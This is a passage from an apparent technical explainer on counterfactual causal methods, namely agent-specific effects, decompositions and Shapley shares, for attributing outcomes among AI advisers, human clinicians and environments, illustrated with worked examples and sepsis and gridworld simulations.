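Adding some randomness to the example shows how the interventional and counterfactual effects are related. Suppose the reviewer still always accepts E but overrides C only half the time, depending on a noise term. When C is recommended, the score is 0 if the reviewer overrides it and 10 if they accept it (the patient is weak and gets the drug), for an average of 5. In the mixed run, the reviewer always accepts C and never gives the drug, so the score is always 40. The interventional effect is 40 − 5 = 35. The counterfactual effect is 40 in a run where the reviewer overrode C and 30 in a run where they accepted it, and these average to 35. An investigator looking into one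 patient's death wants the counterfactual effect for that case, either 40 or 30, because the record already shows what the reviewer did.

Computing either version from data takes an extra assumption about the noise, such as noise monotonicity, since neither is identifiable in general.

### When the adviser acts again

In every row of the table, the reviewer-specific effect equals the natural indirect effect with the reviewer's two actions as the intermediate variables. They are equal because the adviser acts only once and there is nobody else whose later actions we would have to hold fixed.

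Suppose the adviser also puts critical patients on a drip in round 2, which adds 5 points to the score. In the factual run the patient is critical and gets both the drug and the drip, so the score is 5. In the alternative run the patient is stable, there is no drip, and the score is 100.

For the agent-specific effect, the reviewer accepts C and withholds the drug, and the adviser gives the drip because that is what the adviser actually did. The patient is weak, gets the drip but not the drug, and scores 45. The effect is 45 − 5 = 40, the same as before. For the natural indirect effect, the adviser is free to react. The patient is now weak rather than critical, so the adviser leaves out the drip, and the effect is 40 − 5 = 35. The 5-point difference comes from the adviser's decision, so it doesn't belong in an effect through the reviewer.

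The same method solves the problem in the second round of the sepsis case, where holding the AI's second suggestion fixed meant that the clinician reacted to an outdated suggestion. With agent-specific effects, we copy her second decision from the alternative run, where she saw whatever the AI would have suggested after E. Her decision therefore includes her reaction to the AI's changed behaviour. When we determine the patient's outcome, we keep the AI's own later suggestions as they were in the factual run.

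### Why no choice of arrows gives 40

In the original example the causal graph has six arrows. The recommendation affects the reviewer's first decision and the patient's condition. The first decision also affects the patient's condition, which affects both the drug decision and the score, and the drug decision affects the score. An analyst can switch each arrow on or off, so there are 64 possible path-specific effects of changing the recommendation from C to E. These are all the values they can take:

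| Effect | How it arises | Number of choices |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Every arrow is on | 1 |
| 90 | The patient becomes stable, but the score still includes the drug | 3 |
| 20 | The stable patient makes the reviewer withhold the drug, but the score is for a critical patient | 1 |
| 10 | The reviewer accepts C, and the weak patient gets the drug | 4 |
| 0 | No change reaches the score | 55 |

The score is 40 only if the patient is weak and does not get the drug. The reviewer withholds the drug only from a stable patient, so the recomputed condition would have to be "stable". The score would then be for a stable patient or, with the arrow off, for the critical patient of the factual run. If the recomputed condition is "weak", the reviewer gives the drug. A score of 40 would therefore require two different conditions, "stable" for the reviewer's decision and "weak" for the score, and neither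 is the factual one.

Combining two calculations can still give 40. The first starts from the run in which the adviser recommends E, changes the recommendation to C, and switches off the arrows into the reviewer's two decisions. The reviewer still accepts and withholds the drug, the patient becomes weak, and the score falls from 100 to 40. This is a path-specific effect of −60 for the opposite change. Adding it to the second calculation, the total effect of 100, gives 40.

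This trick also fails with the drip. The mixed run's score of 45 requires a weak patient, a reviewer responding to a stable patient, and an adviser responding to a critical one. A path-specific calculation that starts from E provides only "stable" and one recomputed condition, so in this case the measure does depend on all three runs.

### Fixed path-specific effects

Triantafyllou and colleagues then generalise path-specific effects so that they cover both notions. For a *fixed path-specific effect*, the analyst sorts the arrows into three groups instead of two. Arrows in a set $g$ pass on values from the alternative run, where the action is $x$. Arrows in a separate set $g^*$ pass on values from the reference run, where it is $x^*$. The remaining arrows, which form the set $q$, pass on whatever the new calculation produces. Each equation becomes

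$$f^i_q = f^i\big(pa^i(q),\; pa^i(g)^e,\; pa^i(g^*)^*,\; u^i\big),$$

where the superscript $e$ marks values from the alternative run and the star marks values from the reference run. The action itself stays at $x^*$ in the new calculation, and the effect is

$$\mathrm{FPSE}^{g,g^*}_{x,x^*}(y)_M = P(y_{x^*})_{M_q} - P(y_{x^*})_M,$$

where $M_q$ is the model with the new equations.

For an agent-specific effect, $g$ contains every arrow that leaves a later action of an effect agent, and $g^*$ contains every arrow that leaves a later action of anyone else. In the original example, $g$ contains the arrow from the reviewer's first decision to the patient, which carries "accept", and the arrow from the drug decision to the score, which carries "no drug". Given C and "accept", the patient's condition is weak, and the score is 40.

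Ordinary path-specific effects are also a special case, once we add the total causal effect:

$$\mathrm{PSE}^{g}_{x,x^*}(y)_M = \mathrm{FPSE}^{\bar g,\varnothing}_{x^*,x}(y)_M + \mathrm{TCE}_{x,x^*}(y)_M.$$

Here $\bar g$ contains the arrows that the path-specific effect leaves out, and $\varnothing$ is the empty set. To calculate the path-specific effect in the example, we start from E and let only the arrow from the recommendation to the patient pass on C. The reviewer accepts, the patient is weak and gets the drug, and the score is 10, which is 90 less than the 100 under E. The path-specific effect is therefore −90 + 100 = 10.

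An analyst could sort the arrows in strange ways here as well, so the general notion doesn't determine which effects are worth computing. Agent-specific effects narrow the options, because the choice of agents determines how the arrows are sorted. With two agents, there are only three possible sets of effect agents, however many rounds the treatment lasts.

Some definitions of path-specific effects are wider than the arrow-based one and do include the 40. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, define "path interventions", which set the value of a cause separately for each whole path rather than for each arrow. In the example, suppose the recommendation is C for the path that runs straight from the recommendation to the patient to the score, and E for the other three paths. The score is then for a patient who received C from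 a reviewer who accepted it, while the drug decision responds to a patient who received E. The result is 40. Triantafyllou and colleagues' claim that path-specific effects can't express their measure therefore holds for effects defined by sets of arrows.

Statisticians working on several intermediate variables use mixed quantities of this sort too. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) includes the expression

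$$Y(a^*, Z(a^*), M(a, Z(a))),$$

in which the outcome $Y$ depends on $Z$ as it would be under one treatment, while a later variable $M$ responds to $Z$ as it would be under the other. If $Z$ is the patient's condition and $M$ the drug decision, this is the same kind of split that the reviewer-specific effect needs.

This freedom is a problem because it allows so many possible effects. In *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014) count 32 path-specific effects with just two intermediate variables, one of which affects the other. There are 24 ways to choose one effect for each of the four routes so that they add up to the total effect.

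Agent-specific effects use one particular rule to set the paths. A path gets the alternative action if its last agent, the one closest to the outcome, is an effect agent, and the factual action otherwise. If E would lead the AI to make a different second suggestion, and the clinician responds to it, the path counts as running through the clinician. If the clinician's acceptance of E changes the patient's condition, and the AI's next suggestion then reaches the patient without changing what the clinician does, the path counts as running through the AI.

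This rule is convenient because each path has only one last agent. It is much less clear whether the rule is right for accountability. Someone who only gives instructions never comes last, so by this measure no effect passes through them.

Triantafyllou and colleagues give a similar example in their later paper. Two software actors move around a grid, delivering objects on instructions from a language model, the Planner. When one actor picks up a green object instead of a pink one, the Planner sends it to a different delivery point. Yet the Planner's share of the effect is zero, because it can't move anything itself. This result is correct by the definition, but a manager would be unlikely to escape blame by arguing that they only gave instructions.

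### What the analyst has to choose

The effect can depend heavily on the reference action, which the definition takes as given. For the counterfactual version, Triantafyllou and colleagues use the factual action, but they note that any other action could serve. In the original example, recommending E instead of C has a reviewer-specific effect of 40. If E is the reference, recommending C instead has a reviewer-specific effect of −100. In the mixed run, the adviser recommends E, but the reviewer reacts as though it were C, overriding it and later giving the drug. The patient is critical and the score is 0, compared with 100 under E.

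The reviewer accounts for either 40 or all 100 points of the difference between these two runs, depending on the reference action. With C as the reference, we keep the adviser's mistake and ask how many points a better reaction from the reviewer would have saved. With E, we keep the good advice and ask how many points the reviewer's reaction to C would have lost. Both questions are sensible, but for an inquiry into what happened, the factual action, C, seems the better reference because the adviser did recommend it and the patient bore the consequences.

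How the analyst describes the actions matters at least as much, and the formal definition doesn't determine which description to use. The 40 depends on recording the reviewer's first decision as "accept" or "override". Suppose we instead record the treatment the reviewer orders, which is just as natural if every order needs the reviewer's signature. The reviewer's action in the alternative run is then "give E". When we copy that action into the mixed run, the patient gets E although the adviser recommended C. The patient is stable, there is no drug, and the score is 100. The events and everyone's rules are the same as before, but the whole effect now passes through the reviewer.

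A defender of the measure could answer that the description should reflect who decides. A reviewer who signs whatever arrives isn't choosing a treatment, so "accept" describes the reviewer's action more accurately. But that is a judgement about responsibility, which the analyst has to make before starting the calculation.

The analyst also chooses the set of effect agents. If different people handle the two rounds of review, the effect is 10 through the first reviewer alone, 20 through the second alone, and 40 through both together. Treating a hospital ward as one agent will therefore give a different result from listing its staff separately, and the ward's effect can't be recovered by adding up the individual ones.

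The set may also include the agent whose action we are changing. In the version with the drip, the adviser acts again in round 2. If the adviser and the reviewer are both effect agents, the adviser's later action also comes from the alternative run, where the patient was stable and needed no drip. The mixed score falls from 45 to 40, so the effect falls from 40 to 35. The effect through the adviser alone is −5.

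Including the actor in the set makes sense for measuring how much of an effect runs through any agent's later decisions, but it can mislead someone who wants to know about the other agents. In the grid example, the entire effect "through the agents" ran through the later moves of the actor that had picked up the green object. To measure the effect through others, the analyst has to leave the actor out of the set, so that the actor's later actions stay at their factual values.

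All of this assumes that everyone's policy is fixed, so the other agents can respond to what happens but can't change how they respond. An analyst can build in some memory by including past recommendations in the state, which lets the reviewer's rule depend on them. But the model still doesn't cover a reviewer who changes the rule itself after a bad week. Triantafyllou and colleagues mention people whose policies change over time as a topic for later research.

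### The sepsis simulation

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the measure in the same sepsis simulator they used to compute the path-specific effects. The simulator describes each patient by heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen and glucose, and 20% of patients have diabetes, which changes how their glucose fluctuates. In each round, an AI suggests one of eight treatments, which are the possible combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation, including none. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier.

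The clinician is also a program, and the researchers computed its policy from the simulator's true probabilities. They computed the AI's policy from slightly wrong probabilities, which make antibiotics more effective and vasopressors less effective than they are in the simulator. The AI therefore suggests antibiotics too often and vasopressors too rarely, which gives the clinician a reason to override it. In 1,000 test runs, the two policies had similar rates of bad outcomes, though patients under the clinician's policy tended to leave hospital sooner.

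The researchers used the same failed runs, 100 at each level of trust, and the same 9,197 changes of action across all levels, each with a total counterfactual effect of at least 0.8. Some changes were to the AI's actions and some to the clinician's. The researchers asked whether a patient who died in round 9, for example, would have avoided dying at that point, not whether the treatment would eventually have succeeded.

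For the AI's actions, the average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose and reached zero when the clinician trusted the AI completely. The path-specific effect fell less clearly and stayed positive even under complete trust. For the clinician's actions, the effect through the AI grew with trust. Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that their measure suits this setting better because it agrees more closely with "standard intuition".

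The effect at full trust is zero by definition, however, because a clinician who always accepts does the same thing in the alternative run as in the factual run, as in the bottom row of the first table. The zero also depends on recording her acceptance as doing nothing. If the simulation had recorded the treatment she allowed as her own action, the whole total effect would have passed through her at full trust.

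At an intermediate trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the AI's selected actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In these cases, the change in the clinician's behaviour would probably have kept the patient alive at that point even if the AI's own suggestions had stayed the same. An investigator who had only the total effect could easily have credited the AI's alternative treatment with the rescue, so the concern that motivated the measure is a practical one, at least in this simulator.

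The figure applies only to actions with very large total effects, so we can't use it to determine how often ordinary suggestions work through the clinician. An effect of 0.75 through the clinician also doesn't mean that the treatment itself contributed little, because the two effects can overlap. In the version of the small example where C makes the patient critical, the direct effect is 90 points and the effect through the reviewer is 20, but the total effect is only 100.

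The simulation also differs from the story that motivated it. The paper begins with a clinician who might respond differently to E than to C. But as the paper describes the simulated clinician, one parameter fixes her probability of overriding the AI in every state, so she is no more likely to reject E than C. The AI's suggestion seems to influence her mainly by changing the patient's condition, which she responds to when she next chooses a treatment. The simulation therefore tests the measure on delayed reactions, which arrow-based effects handle badly, but not on distrust of a particular treatment. Real clinicians also adopt parts of a suggestion and reject others, whereas the simulated clinician picks her own treatment regardless of what the AI proposed.

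Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the measure could reveal how much a clinician trusts an AI. In this setting it would be easier to count the clinician's overrides, which are already in the record. The measure would add something if we wanted to know how much the clinician's trust had affected the patients.

The pattern seems fairly stable. The calculation relied on noise monotonicity with a chosen ordering of each variable's values, and five other randomly chosen sets of orderings led to similar conclusions. In their later paper, Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same trend in 600 failed runs with a related measure. But no people took part in these experiments, either as clinicians or as judges of whether the numbers matched their sense of who had influenced what. The researchers recommend checking the measure against human intuitions and norms before using it in practice, especially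 in healthcare.

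## Dividing an effect between the agents and their environment

In the adviser–reviewer example, recommending E instead of C would have raised the score by 100, and 40 of those points pass through the reviewer. The other 60 presumably come from the treatment's own effect on the patient. In their later paper, Triantafyllou and colleagues turn this idea into a formula that splits any total counterfactual effect into a part that passes through the agents and a part that passes through their environment. The environment, here the patient's body, is whatever turns the current state and the agents' actions into the next state. They then divide the agents' part among the individual agents and the environment's part among the successive states.

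### Two parts that don't add up

The agents' part is the agent-specific effect with everybody included as an effect agent, even the agent whose action we are changing. The most obvious candidate for the environment's part is the *state-specific effect*, which is the effect of an action when we hold all later actions at their factual values:

$$\mathrm{SSE}_{a,a^*}(Y\mid\tau) = \mathbb{E}[Y_a\mid\tau;M]_{M^{do(F)}} - \tau(Y).$$

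Here $a$ is the alternative action, $a^*$ is the factual one, and $F$ sets every later action to its recorded value.

These two parts add up to 40, not the total of 100. The adviser acts only once, so the agents' part is the reviewer's 40. The state-specific effect here is the same as the natural direct effect, which is 0 because the reviewer still overrides the recommendation.

A table of all four combinations shows what is missing:

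| | Reviewer acts as in the factual run (override, drug) | Reviewer acts as under E (accept, no drug) |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser recommends C | 0 | 40 |
| Adviser recommends E | 0 | 100 |

The factual run is at the top left and the alternative run at the bottom right. The agents' part is the step to the right along the top row, and the state-specific effect is the step down the left column. Both steps start from the factual run, so neither includes what happens when the patient gets E and the reviewer cooperates.

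Triantafyllou and colleagues found a worse mismatch in the gridworld from the previous section, where the Planner directs two actors. Each cell in a coloured corridor carries a random penalty, which is much smaller if the object being carried matches the corridor's colour. In the factual run, the second actor carried a pink object through the pink corridor, earning 180 points for the delivery and losing 100 in penalties. If it had picked up the green object instead, the Planner would have sent it to the green delivery point. In one sampled run where this happened, the actor earned 150 points and lost 55, which is 15 points more overall than in the factual run (ignoring a small deduction for each step).

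If we change only the route or only the object, the actor carries a pink object through the green corridor or a green object through the pink one. According to the paper's list of rewards, an actor with a mismatched object loses at least 30 points in each of the four cells, so it nets at most 60, compared with 80 in the factual run. The agents' part and the state-specific effect are therefore both negative, although the total effect is positive.

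### The formula and its proof

Triantafyllou and colleagues keep the agents' part and measure the environment's part from the other end. The *reverse state-specific effect* is the change in outcome when all later actions are those that follow the alternative act, but we switch the act itself back to the factual one:

$$\mathrm{SSE}_{a^*,a}(Y\mid\tau) = \mathbb{E}[Y\mid\tau;M]_{M^{do(I)}} - \mathbb{E}[Y_a\mid\tau],$$

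where $I$ sets every later action to the value it would have had under $a$. In the table, this is the step up the right column, from 100 to 40. Taking E away from the patient while the reviewer goes on cooperating costs 60 points, so the reverse state-specific effect is −60.

The decomposition theorem is then

$$\mathrm{TCFE}_{a}(Y\mid\tau) = \mathrm{ASE}^{\{1,\dots,n\}}_{a,a^*}(Y\mid\tau) - \mathrm{SSE}_{a^*,a}(Y\mid\tau),$$

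which in the example is 100 = 40 − (−60).

For the proof, let $m$ be the expected outcome of the mixed run with everybody as an effect agent. Adding and subtracting $m$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_a\mid\tau] - \tau(Y) = \big(m - \tau(Y)\big) - \big(m - \mathbb{E}[Y_a\mid\tau]\big).$$

The first bracket is the agents' part, and the second is the reverse state-specific effect.

The parts would add up for any other number $m$ too, so this is no evidence that they measure anything useful. Their meaning comes entirely from the choice of the middle run.

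Triantafyllou and colleagues apply the formula to the failed sepsis treatment from the first section, where an override by the clinician would have had a total effect of about 0.82 on success. Of this effect, 0.374 (45.6%) runs through the later decisions of the clinician and the AI, and 0.446 (54.4%) through the change in the patient's state. The first figure includes the clinician's own later decisions, so it does not isolate the effect that runs through other agents.

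Percentages like these only make sense when both parts have the same sign as the total effect. In the gridworld, the agents' part is negative, so the environment's part must be larger than the total effect.

### The same total in the other order

The theorem extends Pearl's result on direct and indirect effects, as Triantafyllou and colleagues point out. Pearl gave that result in two forms. The second section of this account used the one that starts with the indirect effect. The other starts with the natural direct effect:

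$$\mathrm{TE}(x,x^*;Y) = \mathrm{NDE}(x,x^*;Y) - \mathrm{NIE}(x^*,x;Y).$$

Triantafyllou and colleagues carry over only the first form, but the second works too:

$$\mathrm{TCFE}_{a}(Y\mid\tau) = \mathrm{SSE}_{a,a^*}(Y\mid\tau) - \mathrm{ASE}^{\{1,\dots,n\}}_{a^*,a}(Y\mid\tau).$$

The last term is a reverse agent-specific effect, which measures how the outcome changes when we keep the alternative act but return everyone's later actions to what they were in the factual run. The following figures are a new calculation for the invented example and don't come from the paper. The state-specific effect is 0. The score falls from 100 at the bottom right of the table to 0 at the bottom left, so the reverse agent-specific effect is −100. The second form therefore gives 100 = 0 − (−100).

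| Order | Environment's part | Agents' part |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first (Triantafyllou and colleagues) | 60 | 40 |
| Environment first | 0 | 100 |

Both splits are exact and describe the same run. The treatment accounts for most of the effect in one and none of it in the other. The order would make no difference in a linear model, but it matters here because E helps the patient only if the reviewer lets the patient have it.

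One way to choose the order is by what we want to find out. A researcher might study, for example, whether a college preparation course works by making students more self-aware. In *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019) recommend taking the direct effect first if the researcher assumes there is a direct effect and wonders whether there is also an indirect one. They recommend the opposite order if the researcher assumes an indirect effect and wonders whether there is also a direct one, and reporting both orders if the researcher assumes neither. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the first situation was more common, and they had never come across a methodological paper that presented only the indirect-first order, which is the order Triantafyllou and colleagues use.

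Still, there is a good case for the agents-first order here. The original worry about the sepsis patient was that E might look better only because the clinician responds to it differently. Someone with that worry takes the clinician's response as given and wants to know whether E does anything more for the patient. Under the agents-first order, it does, because E adds 60 points once the reviewer cooperates. Under the environment-first order, E gets no credit, but only because the reviewer's override keeps the patient from receiving it.

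The environment-first order looks better when the reviewer's conduct is in question. Investigators might assume that the adviser should have recommended E and ask how much depended on the reviewer accepting it. All 100 points did, because E achieves nothing if the reviewer overrides it and gives the drug, so the figure of 40 would be too low.

We can't use timing to decide how to divide the effect either. In a longer treatment, the agents and the patient's body take turns acting, so neither comes first as a whole.

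We could also average over the two orders, which gives the agents 70 points and the environment 30. One advantage is consistency, since Triantafyllou and colleagues also average over orders when they divide the agents' part among individuals. But the average mixes the answers to two different questions, and it isn't clear how a hospital would use it.

### The part that belongs to both

The two orders disagree about 60 points, and mediation analysis has a name for them. VanderWeele proposed dividing a total effect into four components, one of which, the *mediated interaction*, needs both the action itself and the response to it. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives a general formula for this component, which amounts to asking how much the response changes the effect of the action:

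$$\mathrm{INT}_{med} = \big(Y_{a,Z_a} - Y_{a^*,Z_a}\big) - \big(Y_{a,Z_{a^*}} - Y_{a^*,Z_{a^*}}\big),$$

where $Z_a$ is the response to action $a$. If the response is the reviewer's two actions, these are the four cells of the table, and the result is (100 − 40) − (0 − 0) = 60.

In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) explain the idea with two kinds of bodily damage. In their example of pure mediation, a high dose of radiation can damage the gonads and cause infertility. The damage is permanent, so it causes infertility even if the exposure has ended. Their example of mediated interaction is acid reflux, which inflames the oesophagus and can lead to cancer. In their simplified account, the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it leads to cancer only while the reflux continues.

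The reviewer's 40 points are like the radiation damage. They would appear even without E, as long as the reviewer behaved as though E had been recommended. The remaining 60 need both E and the reviewer's response to it. So the most informative description has three parts: 0 points from the treatment alone, 40 from the reviewer's response alone, and 60 from the two together. Each of the two orders assigns all 60 of those joint points to either the treatment or the reviewer's response.

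The three-part description doesn't give a single percentage for each side. When the joint part is this large, such a percentage mostly reflects the order of the calculation. The sepsis figures of 45.6% and 54.4% also come from the agents-first order, and the other order could give a different split.

### Sharing the agents' part

Once we have the agents' part, we may want to know how much of it is due to each agent. We can't work this out from the separate agent-specific effects, because they needn't add up either. With a different reviewer for each round, the separate effects were 10 and 20, but the joint effect was 40.

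Triantafyllou and colleagues share out the joint effect with the Shapley value, a rule from the theory of cooperative games. We imagine the agents joining the set of effect agents one at a time and record how much the effect changes as each one joins. An agent's share is the average of these changes over all possible orders of joining. For agent $j$ among $n$ agents, the share is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,n\}\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Big[\mathrm{ASE}^{S\cup\{j\}} - \mathrm{ASE}^{S}\Big],$$

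where $S$ runs over the sets of agents that could have joined before $j$, and the effect through the empty set is 0.

In an invented case, the effect on the chance of recovery is 0.1 through the AI alone, 0.2 through the clinician alone, and 0.5 through both. The AI adds 0.1 if it joins first and 0.3 if it joins second, since it then raises the effect from 0.2 to 0.5. Its share is the average, 0.2. The clinician adds 0.2 when joining first and 0.4 when joining second, for a share of 0.3. The two shares add up to 0.5. By the same method, the first reviewer gets 15 of the 40 points and the second gets 25.

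A share can be negative. In the version of the example with the drip, the adviser's share is −5 and the reviewer's is 40.

The argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- *Efficiency:* The shares add up to the whole of the agents' part.
- *Invariance:* An agent who never changes the effect by joining, whoever has joined already, gets nothing.
- *Symmetry:* Two agents who always add the same amount get the same share.
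- *Contribution monotonicity:* An agent's share depends only on what that agent adds by joining. If an agent adds at least as much in one situation as in another, whoever has joined already, its share must be at least as large.

Triantafyllou and colleagues use a 1985 theorem by the game theorist Young to prove that only one set of shares satisfies the four conditions.

The fourth condition is the easiest to reject if the purpose is to assign responsibility, because it makes the shares depend only on the agents' effects on the outcome. Other factors, such as who was in charge and who could have known better, are excluded. A senior doctor and a student whose actions have the same effects therefore get equal shares.

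The result also depends on how we count the agents. Suppose 60 points appear only if both the AI and the night staff respond differently, so each gets 30. If we instead count the night staff as two people, and all three agents must respond differently for the points to appear, each gets 20. The AI's share falls by a third, although its behaviour and the outcome are the same.

In the sepsis simulator, the sum of the clinician-specific and AI-specific effects differed from the joint effect through both agents by up to 95%. Triantafyllou and colleagues generated 600 failed treatments, selected 8,728 alternative actions with a total effect of at least 0.8 on the final outcome, and computed all three effects for each action. The Shapley shares always summed to the joint effect, as they must, and varied with the clinician's trust in the same way as the original measure.

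In the single sepsis case, the AI accounted for about 26.5% of the total effect and the clinician for about 19.1%. These figures follow from the researchers' suggestion that the clinician might bear 73.5% of the blame if she could not have foreseen the AI's responses.

### Why the Planner gets nothing

The gridworld results show what these shares leave out. The first actor gets a zero share because it does the same thing whichever object the second actor picks up. The Planner also gets a zero share, which is harder to accept because the second actor presumably would not have taken the green route without the Planner's new instruction.

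Suppose that, in the mixed run, we add the Planner to the set of effect agents but leave out the second actor. The Planner gives the instruction "go to green", as it would in the alternative run, but the calculation sets the actor's moves to their factual values, so the actor still walks to the pink delivery point. If we instead include the actor and leave out the Planner, the actor takes the green route even though the Planner still tells it to go to pink. The Planner's instructions can affect the reward only through the actors' moves, and the calculation always takes those moves from one of the two earlier runs. Adding the Planner therefore never changes the outcome, so by the invariance condition its share must be zero, and the second actor gets the whole of the agents' part.

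In a second experiment, Triantafyllou and colleagues instead changed the Planner's action so that it told the second actor to pick up the green object, and the actor obeyed. The total effect is the same as when the actor picks up the green object by itself, because the rest of the run is the same. But both state-specific effects are now zero, and the whole effect runs through the second actor.

This follows from where each action falls in the sequence. If the act under study is the actor's choice of object, the change of object is part of the act, and its influence on the penalties belongs to the environment. If the act is the Planner's instruction, the actor's choice comes later and counts as a response. The instruction does not affect the penalties by itself, so the environment's part is zero. An investigator who hears that an effect was "entirely due to the agents" therefore needs to know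 which act the calculation started from, because the same physical events may give the environment a part larger than the total when the calculation starts from a different act.

### Dividing the environment's part among the states

The environment's part of the effect can pass through many states, and it might be useful to know which ones matter most. To measure this, Triantafyllou and colleagues adapt a method from *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2020). Most of what happens at any variable in a causal model comes from its causes. To isolate what a variable itself adds, Janzing and colleagues write each variable as a function of all the noise terms that feed into it, directly or through other variables. A variable's *intrinsic causal contribution* is then the information that its own noise term adds about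 the outcome.

They interpret this causally using "structure-preserving interventions", which randomise a variable in a way that imitates its usual dependence on its causes, so the overall pattern of the data stays the same. An ordinary intervention would cut the variable off from its causes.

For the sepsis patient, the calculation goes roughly as follows.

1. Draw noise values that fit the factual run.
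2. For each draw, compute the outcome of the mixed run minus the outcome of the alternative run. Call this difference $\Delta Y$. Its average is the reverse state-specific effect.
3. Measure how much $\Delta Y$ still varies once we know all the noise from before state $S_k$.
4. Measure how much it still varies once we also know the noise at $S_k$. The reduction is that state's intrinsic contribution.
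5. Give each state a fraction of the reverse state-specific effect in proportion to its contribution.

With $U^{<S_k}$ for the earlier noise and $U^{S_k}$ for the noise at $S_k$, the contribution is

$$\mathrm{ICC}(S_k) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\Delta Y\mid\tau,U^{<S_k})\mid\tau\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\Delta Y\mid\tau,U^{<S_k},U^{S_k})\mid\tau\big],$$

and the state's score is

$$\psi_{S_k} = \frac{\mathrm{ICC}(S_k)}{\mathrm{Var}(\Delta Y\mid\tau)}\cdot \mathrm{SSE}_{a^*,a}(Y\mid\tau).$$

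The scores of the states after the act add up to the reverse state-specific effect, provided that $\Delta Y$ varies. In the original adviser–reviewer example nothing is random, so $\Delta Y$ doesn't vary and the method doesn't divide the 60 points. Janzing and colleagues also average over different orders of the variables, again with the Shapley value. Triantafyllou and colleagues don't need to, because the states are already ordered in time.

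Suppose that the benefit of E, given a cooperative reviewer, averages 60 points. Luck in round 1 adds or subtracts 20 points with equal probability, and luck in round 2 adds or subtracts 10. The variances are 400 and 100, so the method attributes 80% of the benefit (48 points) to the first state after the recommendation and 20% (12 points) to the second.

Suppose instead that E always produces 60 points in round 1, and the only luck is one point either way in round 2. All of the variance then comes from round 2, so the second state is credited with all 60 points, even though the benefit arose in round 1. The score measures where the uncertainty about the effect lies, which may not be where the effect happens.

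The researchers' gridworld result has the same feature. The method picked out the four moments when the second actor crosses the coloured cells, the only source of randomness. The scores declined from the first cell to the last, even though cells of the same colour have, by design, the same average penalty and differ only in how much it varies. Triantafyllou and colleagues attribute the decline to greater uncertainty about the earlier penalties. The scores therefore do not show where the actor gained the most points.

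The noise at $S_k$ also includes the noise in the actions that the agents take in that state. If a clinician overrides the AI at random 30% of the time, the uncertainty about her decision counts towards the score of the patient's state at that moment. So how the environment's part is divided among the states can partly reflect how unpredictable the agents are.

The scores do help in deciding what to find out. In the single sepsis case, nearly all of the score went to the patient's state at step 13, three steps after the clinician's decision. If we knew what that state would have been, we could calculate the environment's part with almost no uncertainty, whereas knowing any earlier state would help much less. Triantafyllou and colleagues repeated the analysis for 437 alternative actions, each taken between 4 and 10 rounds before the end of a failed treatment. For most of them, a few states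 accounted for most of the score, however long the rest of the treatment lasted. An investigator with limited time could ask medical experts about those states first.

### How stable the numbers are

In the gridworld, the researchers could compute the true values directly, and these fell within the standard errors of the estimates. They couldn't do this for the sepsis simulator, so they repeated the calculations with 10 different random seeds, and the estimates varied little. Changing the orderings used for noise monotonicity, as in the earlier paper, again led to similar conclusions, especially about the average split between the agents and the environment. These checks concern the accuracy of the calculation and can't show that agents-first is the right order or that variance is the right basis for dividing the environment's part.

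### Crediting actions instead of channels

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) also uses the Shapley value, but to decide which of an AI agent's actions deserve credit for a result, so that the agent can learn from them. It divides the result of a whole run among all the actions that led to it, whereas Triantafyllou and colleagues divide the effect of one action among the channels that carry it.

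They compare the result with what would have happened if a baseline policy had chosen some of the actions. The other actions stay the same unless the situation changes, in which case the agent responds to the new situation. An action's credit is its average contribution over all possible orders of replacing the actions. This credit therefore includes effects that pass through later decisions.

We can extend the method to several agents, here the adviser and the reviewer. The baseline is to recommend E, accept it and withhold the drug. Replacing one action at a time gives the overlapping totals from the first section (100, 10 and 20). The Shapley value reduces these to 81⅔ for the recommendation, 6⅔ for the override and 11⅔ for the drug, which add up to the 100 points lost. The override's share is small because there is no override to correct when E is recommended.

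The baseline matters as much here as the reference action does for an agent-specific effect. Li and colleagues tested their method on a small puzzle in which an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in 13 steps. When the baseline was random behaviour, nearly every step received similar credit. When it was a policy that always walks straight towards the goal and ignores walls, the credit went to fetching the key, opening the door and the earlier moves that the baseline would have got wrong. The steps after the door received almost none, because the baseline would have taken them anyway.

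This method suits training, where the aim is to learn which actions to repeat. It doesn't separate the adviser's medical judgement from the reviewer's reaction, because the 81⅔ points for the recommendation include both.

### What the calculations cost

The exact Shapley division needs an agent-specific effect for every non-empty set of agents. That means three effects for two agents and 1,023 for ten, and each further agent roughly doubles the number. For larger groups, Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest a known sampling method. The number of effects it needs grows only in proportion to $n(\log n)^2$ for $n$ agents, and its approximate shares still add up to the whole.

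Dividing the environment's part takes less computation, because the computation grows in proportion to the number of time-steps. An analyst can reduce it further by treating several consecutive states as one. If a single state accounts for nearly all of the score, a binary search will find it in a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the treatment's length.

Li and colleagues face a larger version of the first problem because they treat every action as a separate member of the group, and a run of 100 actions has about $10^{30}$ possible sets. Their estimator samples a few sets and uses each one to update the credit of every action at once, so the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the length of the run.

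In systems built on language models, running the agents may take most of the computing time. Each replay of a run requires querying every agent in each new situation, and estimating a single effect takes many replays. In the gridworld, running the Planner took more than 90% of each replay's time, although its share of the effect was zero.

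## Responsibility measured by actual causes and by the power to prevent

All the measures so far divide the size of an effect among routes, agents or states. A rival approach is to start from one bad outcome and ask whose actions were critical to it, or who could have prevented it. An inquiry into a patient's death would probably begin with those questions. This approach can also include someone whom effect measures leave out, such as a reviewer who does the same harmful thing whatever the adviser recommends.

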